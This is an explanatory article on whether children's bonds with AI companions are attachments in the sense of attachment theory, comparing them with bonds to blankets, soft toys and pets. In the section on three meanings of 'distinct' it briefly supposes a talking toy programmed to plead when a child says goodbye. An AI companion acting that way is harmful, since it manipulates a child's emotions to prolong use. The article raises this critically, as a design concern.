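# How children's attachments to responsive AI companions differ from bonds with pets and toys

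## Attachment theory and the things children bond with

An AI companion is a toy, robot or app that uses artificial intelligence to maintain an ongoing social relationship with its user. These products range from talking soft toys for three-year-olds to chat apps whose young users are mostly teenagers. Children also bond strongly with objects and animals. Many toddlers will not sleep without a particular blanket or soft toy, known as a comfort object (the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called it a "transitional object"), and many older children see their dog as part of the family. An AI companion is manufactured, like a blanket, and responds to the child, like a dog, but unlike either it can hold a conversation.

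In attachment theory, the branch of psychology that explains why young children cling to the people who look after them, an attachment is a lasting bond with a particular individual whom the child seeks for safety and comfort. The definition can include an object if the child seeks it in the same way. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost anything a person likes. A child may play with a toy every day and enjoy it very much without being attached to it in this sense.

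### Bowlby's attachment system

The British child psychiatrist John Bowlby (1907–1990) developed attachment theory in the decades after the Second World War, when hospitals kept parents off the wards and boarding schools and institutions separated many other children from their families. Most specialists then believed that babies loved their mothers because their mothers fed them, so any adult who supplied food and physical care would do. Granqvist (2020), in *Normative Features of Attachment*, describes two bodies of evidence against this view. The American psychologist Harry Harlow separated infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them artificial ones. The infants preferred to cling to a soft, cloth-covered figure rather than the wire figure that supplied their milk. Bowlby and the social workers James and Joyce Robertson filmed children aged one to four during stays in hospitals and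 institutions. The children first protested, searching for their parents and refusing comfort from anyone else. Then they despaired, sleeping and eating badly. Finally, they became detached and accepted care from strangers, which staff could easily mistake for recovery. When their parents came back, these children typically ignored them or pushed them away.

Bowlby concluded that evolution had given infants a motive for staying close to a protector that was as basic as hunger and independent of it. The attachment system works as a cycle. When a two-year-old on a climbing frame hears a large dog bark close by, the threat activates the system, as pain, illness or the caregiver's disappearance would. She stops playing and searches for her father, crying and running towards him. He picks her up and talks to her, and her fear subsides. The feeling of security itself ends the search, as *A Critical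 Exploration of Child-Parent Attachment as a Contextual Construct* notes in its summary of the theory. A minute later she goes back to the climbing frame.

Over many rounds of this cycle, the child forms what Bowlby called a working model, an inner picture of the caregiver as someone who will, or will not, come when needed. The child also treats the caregiver as the stronger and wiser of the two. Bowlby's collaborator, the developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth, observed in *Infant—Mother Attachment* (1979) that babies may have several attachment figures but never many, and that they show which one they prefer when they are sick or tired. She also observed that a badly frightened baby wants close bodily contact in particular. In the homes her team visited, picking the baby up was the most common response to crying and the most effective, but a voice from a phone cannot provide this contact.

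Most AI companions reach children well past infancy, and the attachment system changes with age. Ainsworth, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), places one shift between the third and fourth birthdays, when children begin to understand what their parents want and plan, and can negotiate with them about it. Confidence in that understanding lets them tolerate longer separations with less distress. A ten-year-old who parts calmly from a parent may therefore be as attached as a toddler who cries. In adolescence, children's order of preference among attachment figures changes and relationships outside the family become more important, according to *Exploring mentalization, trust, communication quality, and alienation in adolescents*.

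### The Strange Situation and the four patterns

Ainsworth turned the cycle into a laboratory procedure, the Strange Situation, which mildly alarms a one-year-old so that observers can see how the baby responds. *The Episode of the Strange Situation*, a teaching handout based on Campos and colleagues (1983), lists eight episodes.

1. An observer shows mother and baby into an unfamiliar room and leaves after thirty seconds.
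2. For three minutes the mother sits back while the baby explores.
3. A stranger enters, stays silent for a minute, talks to the mother for a minute, then approaches the baby. The mother slips out.
4. The stranger stays with the baby for up to three minutes and follows the baby's lead.
5. The mother returns, comforts the baby and tries to settle it back into play. She then leaves again, this time saying goodbye.
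6. The baby is alone for up to three minutes.
7. The stranger comes back and again follows the baby's lead.
8. The mother returns and picks the baby up, and the stranger leaves.

The researchers cut a separation short if the baby becomes too upset. In *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*, Ainsworth and Bell (1970) ran the procedure with 56 white, middle-class infants aged 49 to 51 weeks. When their mothers left the room, the babies explored less and cried and searched more, much as Bowlby's cycle predicts.

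Babies differ most at the reunions, and Ainsworth sorted them into three main groups. Secure babies are often distressed by the separation, but they go to the mother when she returns, and her comfort helps them get back to their play (Reisz, Duschinsky and Siegel, 2017, *Disorganized attachment and defense*). Avoidant babies rarely cry when she leaves, and when she comes back they turn away from her or busy themselves with the toys. They look calm, but *Effects of Social Support by a Dog on Stress Modulation* (Beetz, Julius and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier findings that such children generally have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol during separation than secure children. Ambivalent babies, also called resistant, are intensely upset by the separation. When the mother returns, they reach for her while fighting her off, and often cannot settle.

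Mary Main and Judith Solomon later added a disorganized category for babies whose behaviour towards the parent is conflicted, confused or fearful. A baby may, for example, freeze, or start towards the parent and stop halfway. A caregiver who frightens the child can lead to this, because the baby wants to approach and flee at once. But there are other causes, and Granqvist, Sroufe and colleagues (2017) warn in *Disorganized attachment in infancy* that the label does not prove maltreatment and is not a diagnosis.

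*The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023) pools more than 285 studies and 20,720 parent-infant pairs. Of the infants, 51.6 per cent were secure, 14.7 per cent avoidant, 10.2 per cent resistant and 23.5 per cent disorganized. The sample includes high-risk families, in which disorganized attachment is more common, so the 23.5 per cent figure probably overstates the rate in a typical group of infants.

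Each pattern describes one relationship, so the same baby can be secure with one parent and disorganized with the other, as Granqvist, Sroufe and their colleagues stress. Coders should not apply the disorganized category after 20 months. Nobody can infer a "secure" or "avoidant" pattern from a seven-year-old's behaviour towards a robot.

### Four markers, and a separate system for giving care

Researchers usually look for four markers to decide whether another kind of bond is an attachment. I-LABS's *Cited References*, a reading list and glossary from the University of Washington, defines each in a line.

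Proximity maintenance means staying close to the attachment figure for comfort and protection, as when a toddler follows her mother from room to room. Separation distress is the stress or anxiety a child feels when the figure leaves, as when a one-year-old cries at the nursery door. A safe haven is someone the child turns to for comfort when upset, as when a boy falls off his scooter and runs past three other adults to reach his grandmother. A secure base gives the child the confidence to explore and play, as when a three-year-old at a birthday party wanders off to the sandpit and glances back now and then at her father. According to *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs*, Ainsworth thought the secure base was the most important of the four because it lets a growing child balance exploring against staying close.

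Many warm relationships show only some of these markers. In *Children's bond with companion animals and associations with psychosocial health*, Groenewoud, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2023) class such bonds as companionship or support.

Protecting and comforting someone else draws on a different set of motives, the caregiving system. A father acts from it when he gets up for a crying baby, and so does a seven-year-old girl when she wraps a mewing kitten in her jumper. Attachment leads the baby to seek comfort, and its cry prompts the parent to give it. In attachment theory, a mother is bonded to her infant but not attached to it, because, as Ainsworth argued in 1989, she does not normally base her own security on the child. This distinction is easy to miss with toys and machines. A boy who tucks in a robot because it has said it is lonely shows tenderness, and perhaps a real bond, but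 this doesn't establish whether he would go to the robot for comfort when frightened.

### Contingency, anthropomorphism and one-sided ties

Contingent responsiveness is behaviour that depends on what the child has just done and follows it closely in time. A father who waits for his baby to babble and then babbles back is responding contingently. A television presenter who asks a question, pauses and says "Well done!" is not responding contingently, because the praise comes whatever the child at home has answered, although a three-year-old may not notice this.

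Attachment researchers look for sensitivity in a parent, as well as contingency. *Attachment to mothers and fathers during middle childhood* defines sensitivity as reading a child's signals correctly and responding to them promptly and appropriately. A prompt reply that picks up the child's exact words can still miss that the child is scared. In Ainsworth's home observations, the mothers of secure babies responded more sensitively throughout the first year, whether feeding them, holding them or answering their cries. Babies whose mothers ignored their signals, or responded late or inappropriately, tended to be anxious. Ainsworth judged that the mothers' behaviour explained much of the difference, but granted that some ambivalent babies may have been difficult from birth.

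Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A child who says her bear is sad because it had to stay home appears to be anthropomorphizing it. She may believe the bear is sad or be knowingly pretending, and an observer cannot tell which from her words alone.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a character or media figure, such as a child's devotion to a cartoon explorer who doesn't know the child exists. The term goes back to Horton and Wohl in 1956. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, extends it to ties with artificially intelligent technology. The fit is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a cartoon, answers the child, even if the affection is one-sided. Writers on parasocial ties also use "attachment" more loosely than attachment theory does. In a survey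 the review summarises, of parents of children aged six months to eight years, attachment means the security and comfort that a favourite character gives, without reference to separation distress or a secure base. It is one component of a parasocial relationship, alongside personification and a belief that the character is real.

### AI companions on sale in 2026

Three overlapping kinds of product matter here. A generative AI toy is a physical toy that talks freely using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Older talking dolls played back recorded phrases. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), an assessment by an American non-profit that reviews media for families, covers two soft toys, Grem and Bondu, and a small robot, Miko 3. All three connect to the internet and use voice recognition. Some AI toys listen constantly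 for a "wake word" that starts a conversation. The toys collect data including voice recordings, transcripts and records of when and for how long the child talks, and most store the data on remote servers.

The toys often use the child's name and bring up earlier conversations. They answer questions, tell jokes and make up stories, sometimes based on the child's interests, and they express excitement or concern about what the child has been doing. The companies present them as friends or companions. Common Sense Media looked at toys for ages 3 to 12, but age labels are a poor guide, since some toys labelled 13+ have advertising that shows children aged three to eight. The organisation advises against AI toys for children aged five and under. It is an advocacy group, and its descriptions of what the products do are easier to check than its verdicts on them.

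A social robot interacts with people in a personal manner, whether or not it uses a language model. Miko 3 is both a social robot and a generative AI toy. Sony's robot dog Aibo is a social robot but not a generative AI toy. It has a camera, microphones and touch sensors, and it barks and moves instead of talking. Some social robots learn to recognise a face, while others start afresh each time. Companies and researchers have used social robots with preschoolers, schoolchildren and nursing home residents. In some laboratory studies, a hidden researcher supplies the robot's replies (the "Wizard of Oz" method), so the child may be reacting to a person's timing and judgement.

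Companion chatbots run on a phone or computer and take in typed text, and often speech and pictures, but they have no body and cannot feel or give a hug. Most keep the chat history, or a set of facts drawn from it, and reply as a character with a name and a personality, which the user can often choose or write. The character may be a friend, a figure from fiction or a romantic partner. The terms of service usually set a minimum age, commonly 13 or 18, but a younger child can get round it by entering a false date of birth if the company checks nothing else. A lonely teenager who talks to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT every night is using it in much the same way as a companion chatbot.

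Anyone who has to judge an AI companion for a child needs to know whether the child's bond with it is a distinct kind or the same bond children form with a blanket or a dog, with conversation added. They also need to know what the child experiences when the companion breaks, changes or goes silent, and whether relying on it replaces people and animals. They then need to use those answers to decide which limits the companion's design should have.

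## How to judge whether a bond is an attachment

The four markers come from research on babies and their parents. They must be applied carefully to a child and a machine, because other behaviour can look like attachment. Ainsworth noticed that babies show whom they prefer when they are sick or tired, and this is a good guide for older children and toys too. What a child does when she is hurt, frightened or exhausted, including which available comfort she chooses, is more useful evidence of attachment than happy play, which reveals little.

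### What to look for in a child

A child who is maintaining proximity keeps the companion near her even when she isn't playing with it. She carries it from the kitchen to the bathroom, wants it in the car and looks for it if it isn't on her bed. Children often treat any new toy this way for a week or two, so it is worth checking again after a few months. Habit is harder to rule out than novelty. A twelve-year-old may open a chatbot on the bus home every day because that is when she has her phone and nothing else to do. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which users' bonds with chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. Comparing good days with bad ones helps to identify habit, because an attached child should want the companion more after a fight at school or when she has a fever, while habitual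 use depends on her daily routine.

A child who shows separation distress when a robot goes away for repair might be miserable, keep asking for it and not settle with anything else. Crying or anger alone does not establish attachment. Many children cry when a parent takes away a tablet, and they would cry as hard over any half-finished game. Children protest when a parent disappears, but a girl whose brother has grabbed her scooter is angry too, because it is hers. What ends the distress is a better clue. If another toy does, the child was probably missing entertainment. If the child wants that particular robot and refuses an identical one from the shop, the tie is to an individual. An older child's calm is weak evidence against attachment, as it is when a parent leaves.

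Suppose a five-year-old wakes from a nightmare with a talking toy on her pillow and her parents next door. If she turns to the toy and calms down, and does so on several nights when she could have gone to her parents, the toy is working as a safe haven. If she picks it up on the way to their room, she may just want it with her for the walk. A cartoon can often stop a child's tears by distracting her, but she has not gone to it for protection.

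Asking for an answer is different from asking for comfort. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in which researchers gave children aged six and eight questions they could put either to a parent, who was waiting in a nearby room with a phone, or to ChatGPT's voice on an iPad. When the question was about reading another person, such as what a look or a silence meant, the children chose ChatGPT more often than the parent. But they were choosing a source of information to help them solve a puzzle, rather than seeking comfort after a fright.

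A secure base is the hardest marker to observe with a machine, because the machine is also something to explore. A four-year-old who questions a talking bear for forty minutes is exploring the bear. For the bear to be a secure base, it has to make her bolder about something else. She might walk into an unfamiliar playroom with it under her arm but hang back without it, or leave it on a bench, try the slide and come back to check on it. Some children are bold anyway, so an observer needs to see her with and without the bear. If the bear told her to try the slide, she may only be obeying it.

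Pretend play can imitate all four markers. In a game of hospitals, a child may run to her robot for protection and weep when it leaves. Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of children using chatbots built on large language models and reports a "dual consciousness" about the chatbots. The phrase would fit a child who treats the chatbot as a friend and, a minute later, as a machine. Pretence tends to stop when something real happens. If a child trips and cuts her knee during the hospital game, who or what she goes to then is better evidence of attachment than anything she did in the game.

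On this test, a bond is an attachment only if the child shows all four markers towards one particular companion, over months, and when really upset. If only two appear, naming those two is more accurate than calling the bond a weak attachment. Feeding the companion or tucking it in is part of the caregiving system and does not count towards any of the four.

### Do users of AI companions meet the test?

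Researchers disagree about whether anyone's bond with an AI companion meets this standard. In the Harvard Business School working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users already show all four markers. As evidence of proximity maintenance, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 users of the companion chatbot Replika, who talked to it every day and fitted it into routines such as lunch or bedtime. In another study, Replika users felt closer to the chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. As evidence of separation distress, De Freitas cites users who mourned after a company changed their companion.

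The main evidence that AI companions can serve as a safe haven is that they relieve loneliness. In experiments, talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. As evidence that they can serve as a secure base, De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students without the chatbot.

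This evidence is uneven. Chatting at lunch and bedtime could be habit, and De Freitas claims only that it "resembles" proximity maintenance. A rating of closeness does not show whether the user seeks the chatbot out when distressed. Relief from loneliness is a kind of comfort, but people in experiments talk to a chatbot because a researcher has asked them to. De Freitas also reports that people who texted a chatbot every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen peer, although the human pairs had met briefly face to face. The college study compared the chatbot with no app, so another engaging activity might have worked as well. De Freitas grants that, of the four markers, the secure base has the most tentative support. The evidence for the different markers also comes largely from different groups of people, and De Freitas describes no group that showed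 all four.

The youngest people in this evidence are teenagers, and De Freitas offers no evidence on younger children. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. Twelve per cent said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, and 18 per cent used them to practise social interactions. The companions are plausibly a safe haven for some of that 12 per cent, but the figures do not show whether those teenagers turned to a particular companion or whether it calmed them.

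Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues were more sceptical in a review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they judged 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions, including the four functions of an attachment. They concluded that people do form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not show true attachment. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is not enough to show attachment, because people can feel supported by a helpline without missing it after the call.

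The records of the review's original search were lost, so the team checked every source against published records. The resulting set is not exhaustive, and two of the 12 studies were preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. De Freitas collects signs of each marker from many studies and proposes attachment as the explanation that fits them all. Impram and Szabo ask whether the studies demonstrated an attachment, which no study could do without testing for a secure base. Dolan also mentions an argument from an earlier review of 30 studies of human-robot interaction that work on emotional bonds with robots rarely builds on established attachment theory. Attachment to an AI companion therefore remains plausible for some users but unproven.

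The dispute also settles little about children, because Impram and Szabo reviewed people's bonds with AI in general. A six-year-old might become attached to a machine more readily than an adult because she is less sure what it is, or less readily because her parents are nearby.

### The seven features

De Freitas makes a further claim, that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", which draw out attachment behaviour especially strongly. The argument compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features:

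- reciprocal: it can respond to what the person does
- empathetic: it appears to understand and respond to the person's emotions
- available: the person can reach it reliably and on demand
- sentient: it seems to have an inner life
- validating: it tends to affirm the person's feelings or point of view
- non-judgmental: it is unlikely to criticise or reject the person
- elicits caregiving: it behaves in ways that make the person want to protect or comfort it

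De Freitas rates each of the seven features as strong, partial or largely absent, and judges that AI companions have all seven to some degree. Pets rate no higher than partial for being empathetic or validating.

The grade for validation is reasonable, since a dog cannot tell a boy that he was right to be upset. The grade for empathy is harder to defend, because the definition depends on how the pet appears to the person, and a dog that leans against a crying boy may well seem to him to have understood. He doesn't have to explain anything to the dog, but he would usually have to tell a text chatbot that he was sad. De Freitas cites no study for this grade and describes the comparison as one between ideal types.

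Other entries look odd when the user is a child. Objects get only partial credit for being non-judgmental, although a teddy bear cannot criticise anyone. A blanket is arguably more available than an AI toy because it needs no battery or internet connection. The list also leaves out touch, which Ainsworth found a badly frightened baby wants most. Including touch would favour soft toys, dogs and parents, and would count against any companion that exists only on a phone.

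Having more of the seven features doesn't reliably mean a stronger bond, either. Replika users expected to mourn a beloved pet more than their AI companion, even though De Freitas says pets have fewer of these features. The list is more useful as a set of hypotheses about what might strengthen a bond, which researchers could test one at a time.

### What the closeness measures leave out

Researchers who study children and robots often measure how close a child feels to a robot, which is simpler to measure than attachment. In one method, the researcher shows the child a series of drawings, each with one circle for the child and another for the robot. The circles range from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. The child picks the drawing that best fits her and the robot, and can then do the same for a parent, a friend, a pet or a favourite toy. By comparing her choices, the researcher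 might learn that she feels closer to the robot than to her teddy but less close to it than to her dog, which a rating of the robot alone would not show.

In *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) argue that picture tasks of this kind do not cover everything closeness involves, and that a child's choice of picture may also reflect how much she trusts the robot or how similar to it she feels. They developed three short questionnaires instead and tested them with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 and a humanoid robot called Nao.

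The children rated each statement on a five-point scale from "does not apply at all" to "applies completely", illustrated with bars of increasing height. The researchers avoided smiley faces, which might have hinted that some answers were better than others, and negative statements, which younger children find hard to rate. Five statements covered closeness, such as "Nao feels like a friend to me". Four covered trust, which the researchers defined as believing that the robot is kind and honest. Another four covered perceived social support, such as "If I were in trouble, I could count on Nao". The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together, to check that the statements measured three separate things. They judged the scales valid and reliable.

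A child could score highly on all three measures without being attached to the robot. She may feel close to a classmate and trust him, yet never go to him for comfort when she is hurt. The support scale comes closest to testing for a marker of attachment, the safe haven, but a child who says she would count on Nao "in trouble" might be thinking of help with homework. Her answer is also a prediction, which may not match how she would behave. Neither the circles nor the questionnaires test for proximity maintenance, separation distress or a secure base.

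Very high scores need particular caution. Van Straten and colleagues note that children in robot studies often give ratings near the top of the scale, possibly to give the answer adults approve of. A child may also agree that a toy is her friend because its maker has told her so.

A questionnaire can have "attachment" in its title without showing that a bond is an attachment. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) describes an AI Attachment Scale developed with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Higher scores were associated with loneliness and social anxiety, but also with positive wellbeing. The scale gave consistent results when people took it again, but this does not establish that they would seek out an AI when frightened. In research from Waseda University, summarised by Neuroscience News, nearly 75 per cent of participants used AI for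 advice, but only 39 per cent saw it as a stable presence. Treating advice-seeking as a sign of attachment would therefore count almost twice as many people as including only those who saw AI as a stable presence.

The Amsterdam researchers preferred questionnaires to observation because the same behaviour can come from several states of mind. This is a fair objection to judging a bond from a single hug or tantrum. Comparing the child's behaviour with and without the companion, or on good days and bad, reduces the problem but does not remove it. For the youngest users, there is little alternative to observation. The Amsterdam team tested nobody under seven, while companies sell AI toys for children as young as three. A parent who notes over several weeks what a three-year-old does when she falls over, wakes at night or visits somewhere new will learn more about attachment than from answers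 on a five-point scale.

### Three meanings of "distinct"

Even good evidence on all four markers would not settle whether children's bonds with AI companions are distinct from their other bonds. People can mean at least three things by "distinct".

People who say that children's attachments to AI companions are different may mean that the pattern of markers is different. Suppose a ten-year-old tells a chatbot her worries every night and feels better, but doesn't mind when her phone is broken for a week. She would be using the chatbot as a safe haven without showing separation distress. To establish that this pattern is typical of AI companions, researchers would have to look for all four markers of attachment (proximity seeking, safe haven, secure base and separation distress) in children's bonds with blankets, pets and people, at similar ages.

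Or they may mean that the bond has a different mechanism. Two children may each hold a bear tightly after a nightmare, one because it is soft and familiar and the other because it answers when she whispers. A parent would see much the same behavior in both. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving children the same bear with its voice switched on or off. De Freitas's seven features are claims about mechanism. *What is Digital Attachment?* also makes a claim partly about mechanism when it proposes treating emotional bonds with technology as a separate category, because its definition requires the technology to respond to the user, or at least seem to.

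The third possibility is that the bond has different consequences. A child may be attached to a talking bear in the same way as to a silent one, and for the same reasons, but a company can change the talking bear's personality overnight or program it to plead when she says goodbye. The talking bear may also take up time she would otherwise spend with friends. These effects matter more to anyone setting limits on design than whether the bond is of a new kind, because a bond may be harmful or harmless whether or not it is new. To measure the effects, researchers would need to follow children with AI companions for months or years and compare them with similar children who have ordinary toys or pets.

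## What a comfort object does for a child

A blanket can't respond to a child, so children's bonds with blankets give some idea of how far attachment can develop without a response. The best-known account of these bonds is a talk that Donald Winnicott gave to the British Psycho-Analytical Society in 1951 and published two years later. He drew on his patients and on what parents told him. Psychologists have since tested parts of his account in playrooms and clinics.

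### Winnicott's transitional object

Winnicott (1958), in *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, traces the comfort object back to thumb-sucking. A baby sucking his thumb may also pull the corner of a blanket into his mouth or stroke his lip with a bit of wool. Between about four and twelve months, he may come to need one of these to get to sleep. Winnicott describes a boy called Y who adopted the end of his blanket at five or six months and liked to tickle his nose with a loose strand. He named it "Baa" as soon as he began to use sounds as words. When he was about a year old, a soft green jersey replaced it. If anyone gave him his Baa, he sucked it at once and stopped being anxious, and near bedtime he fell asleep within minutes.

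Winnicott called a comfort object such as a blanket transitional because the baby uses it while he is still learning to tell himself apart from the world. The baby doesn't quite experience the blanket as coming from outside him, as an adult would, but he isn't hallucinating it either. Parents go along with this and never ask him whether he made it up or someone gave it to him. The baby also has more control over the blanket than he could ever have over his mother. He can't summon it by wishing, but he can grab it, suck it and drop it when he likes.

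A child may cuddle a comfort object one moment and attack it the next, and the object has to survive both. In *Focusing on life rather than illness*, a study of seriously ill children, a four-year-old explained that his toy dragon was worn out because he had "tossed and tugged" it, and that it was always with him. Only the child may change the object. Winnicott observed that mothers let it get dirty and smelly because washing it would interrupt the baby's experience of it and might destroy its value. Much older children can feel the same way. Alice, a foster child in *Understanding the Subjective Well-Being of 10-and-11-year Old Foster Children in Wales*, had never washed the blanket she had owned since birth because it smelled like home.

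Winnicott thought a comfort object must seem to the baby to have some life of its own, through warmth, texture or movement. Warm wool is enough, and the baby supplies the rest of the meaning.

In a healthy child, the object gradually stops mattering as other interests take over, and the child neither forgets nor mourns it. Angus, aged eleven, told Winnicott that he had given away his purple rabbit because it was naughty and fell off the chest of drawers, but that it still visited him. But *Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* cites research in which over 30 per cent of adolescents and young adults said they used such objects.

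Keeping a comfort object past infancy does not seem to be a bad sign. Education Week's *Linus Vindicated ‘Blanket Habit’ Doesn’t Hurt, Study Finds* (1981) describes a comparison of 171 children aged 9 to 13, in which those with a "security blanket" were as adaptable and independent as the rest. Research that relies on adults' memories of childhood is harder to trust. The encyclopedia entry *Security Objects* mentions a follow-up in which 18 per cent of students contradicted their answer from a year earlier about whether they had ever had a comfort object.

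### Blankets in the playroom and the clinic

In 1975 the psychologists Passman and Weisberg took children of about 32 months, some of whom were attached to a blanket, into an unfamiliar playroom. Each child had their mother, a blanket, a favourite hard toy or nothing familiar with them. *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare* (Fortuna, Baor and colleagues, 2014) reports that children with an object they were attached to played and explored without distress for as long as children whose mothers were in the room. They also lasted longer than children who had an object they were not attached to. The blanket did not help both groups, so its softness alone cannot explain the effect.

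In a similar experiment with dummies, *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother for the One-Year-Old*, Halonen and Passman (1978) observed 48 infants in a playroom with their mother, a dummy or no familiar object. The dummy generally led to more play, whether or not the mother had rated her baby as attached to it. The results for the unattached babies show that something can soothe a child and free her to play without being an attachment object.

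Blankets can also comfort children when something unpleasant is happening. Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg (2000), in *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress*, randomly assigned 64 three-year-olds to undergo four routine medical procedures with their mother, a blanket, both or neither. For children attached to their blanket, the blanket reduced distress as much as the mother did, on both behavioural and physiological measures. Having both was no better than having one. The procedures were only moderately upsetting, so the result may not hold for a child who is terrified or in serious pain.

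Touch is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Passman and Adams (1982), in *Preferences for Mothers and Security Blankets and Their Effectiveness as Reinforcers*, found that preschoolers would repeat an action when the reward was just seeing a security blanket, and that this reward worked better for children who were attached to the blanket.

The evidence on sleep is more mixed. *Exploring role of sleep aids in sleep problems in preschool children* describes a four-week programme that used stuffed animals to improve the sleep of Israeli children aged four to six with severe night-time fears. In another trial, giving infants their mothers' shirts had no consistent effect. Adults supplied the object in both trials, so neither tested one the child had already chosen.

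### The copying machine

The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom wanted to know whether a perfect copy of a comfort object would do as well as the original. For *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), they showed children a scientific-looking machine that seemed to duplicate anything placed inside it. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas.

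Hood and Bloom showed 43 children aged three to six a machine that appeared to copy objects. When it copied an ordinary toy, a stretchy man, the children chose the duplicate 62 per cent of the time. Many of the children had also brought the blanket or soft toy they were attached to, and the researchers offered to copy that as well. Four children refused, and those who agreed almost never accepted the copy as equivalent. *Significant Objects Meme (18)* (Glenn, 2010) reprints this summary of the experiment by the science journalist Jonah Lehrer.

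According to the university's account, a quarter of the children refused and most of the others wanted the original back. The two accounts are consistent if only about sixteen children were deciding about an attachment object, which is a small group. The contrast with the stretchy man is still striking, because children found the copy of an ordinary toy slightly more appealing than the original but found a copy of a loved toy unacceptable.

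Hood and Bloom concluded that young children become attached to individual objects, independently of any property they can perceive. A child who rejects an identical robot from the shop while their own is away for repair would show the same pattern. This kind of attachment may take time to develop, though. Winnicott described a boy, Y, who accepted a green jersey in place of his blanket at about one year old, and the youngest children in Hood and Bloom's experiment were three.

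A child may reject a copy of an object without being attached to the original. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object. Children don't rely on the Queen's belongings for comfort, so an object's history can make it irreplaceable for other reasons.

A soft toy that is new to a child is not yet a comfort object, because the child has no history with it. This is true of the toy dog that researchers hand to a child in a stress test and of the stuffed dog they place beside Sony's Aibo. If a robot or a real dog does better than one of these toys, it still has not been compared with the bear the child sleeps with.

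### Toys with minds

One reason a child might reject a copy of a comfort object is that they think the original has a mind. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates*, five- and six-year-olds who saw a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster were more willing to believe that it had copied the hamster's body than its memories. They were even less inclined to think that the second hamster shared the first one's memories when the researchers had given the first one a name.

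A child may treat a toy bear as if it had memories. Gjersoe, Hall and Hood, in *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached*, link this to the bond itself, because children did not attribute mental lives to toys that were merely favourites. Gelman, Davidson and Umscheid (2022) asked 139 children aged three to five whether two favourite toys from home could think or feel happy, and watched how the children behaved towards them, for instance when sharing things out. The children anthropomorphized toys with faces more than toys without. Parents also reported more anthropomorphism at home from children who were attached to a toy with a face. Neither finding establishes whether children love a toy because they imagine that it understands them, or imagine this because they love it.

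A child attached to a toy bear probably knows it is a toy. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* cites evidence that children can tell pretence from reality by age three at the latest. At eleven, Angus had an ordinary grasp of reality but still talked about his rabbit as something that misbehaved and came to visit.

A child who imagines that a toy has feelings also has a reason to look after it. A four-year-old who decides that her teddy bear is cold will wrap it up, although the bear does nothing to prompt her. For children, this casts doubt on De Freitas's argument that AI companions are unique in engaging the caregiving system as well as the attachment system.

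### Comfort objects and the four markers

Many children try to keep a comfort object close, which is called proximity maintenance. Fortuna and her colleagues asked Israeli mothers whether their child had an object that was hard to part with and that the child carried almost everywhere. A third of the children had, or had once had, such an object, most often a piece of cloth such as a cloth nappy, or a soft doll or teddy.

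Most of the evidence on separation distress comes from mothers. In *Attachment to Soft Objects*, Van IJzendoorn, Goossens and colleagues (1983) asked 140 Dutch mothers whether their toddler was inseparable from an object and reacted strongly when it was lost or might be lost. They counted only bonds that had lasted more than six months, to exclude brief interests. About 40 per cent of the children met these criteria. The children who would not let a machine touch their blanket add a little direct evidence, since they were reluctant to risk it even for a moment.

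The medical experiment suggests that a blanket can serve as a safe haven, but the researchers decided which children had one, so it does not show a frightened child going to fetch it. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues note that many children insist on their object when they are tired, ill or under stress, even with their parents close by. The playroom experiment suggests that a blanket can also serve as a secure base. That marker has some of the best evidence for blankets but the weakest for AI companions.

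These findings come from different groups of children, so no single study has found all four markers in the same child. The evidence on chatbots likewise comes from different groups of users. A blanket also does not fit Bowlby's description of an attachment figure as someone stronger and wiser. But for at least some toddlers, the case that the bond with a comfort object is an attachment is stronger than any yet made for a chatbot.

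A comfort object that never responds can calm a child and help her explore. So when a talking bear comforts a child, its conversation may play no part.

### Is the object standing in for a parent?

Bowlby thought roughly that a blanket comforts a child as a substitute for her mother, to whom she is really attached. He held that a child directs attachment behaviour at a substitute when the natural attachment figure is out of reach, for instance when the child is alone in bed. Winnicott agreed that the object stands for the mother or her breast, but thought it just as important that it was not the mother. He wrote that a true transitional object matters more to the infant than the mother does.

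The evidence on preference favours Bowlby. In Passman and Adams's first study, preschoolers chose their mother more often than the blanket, although children attached to a blanket approached it more than they approached nothing. Winnicott was writing about babies, however, and their preferences may be different.

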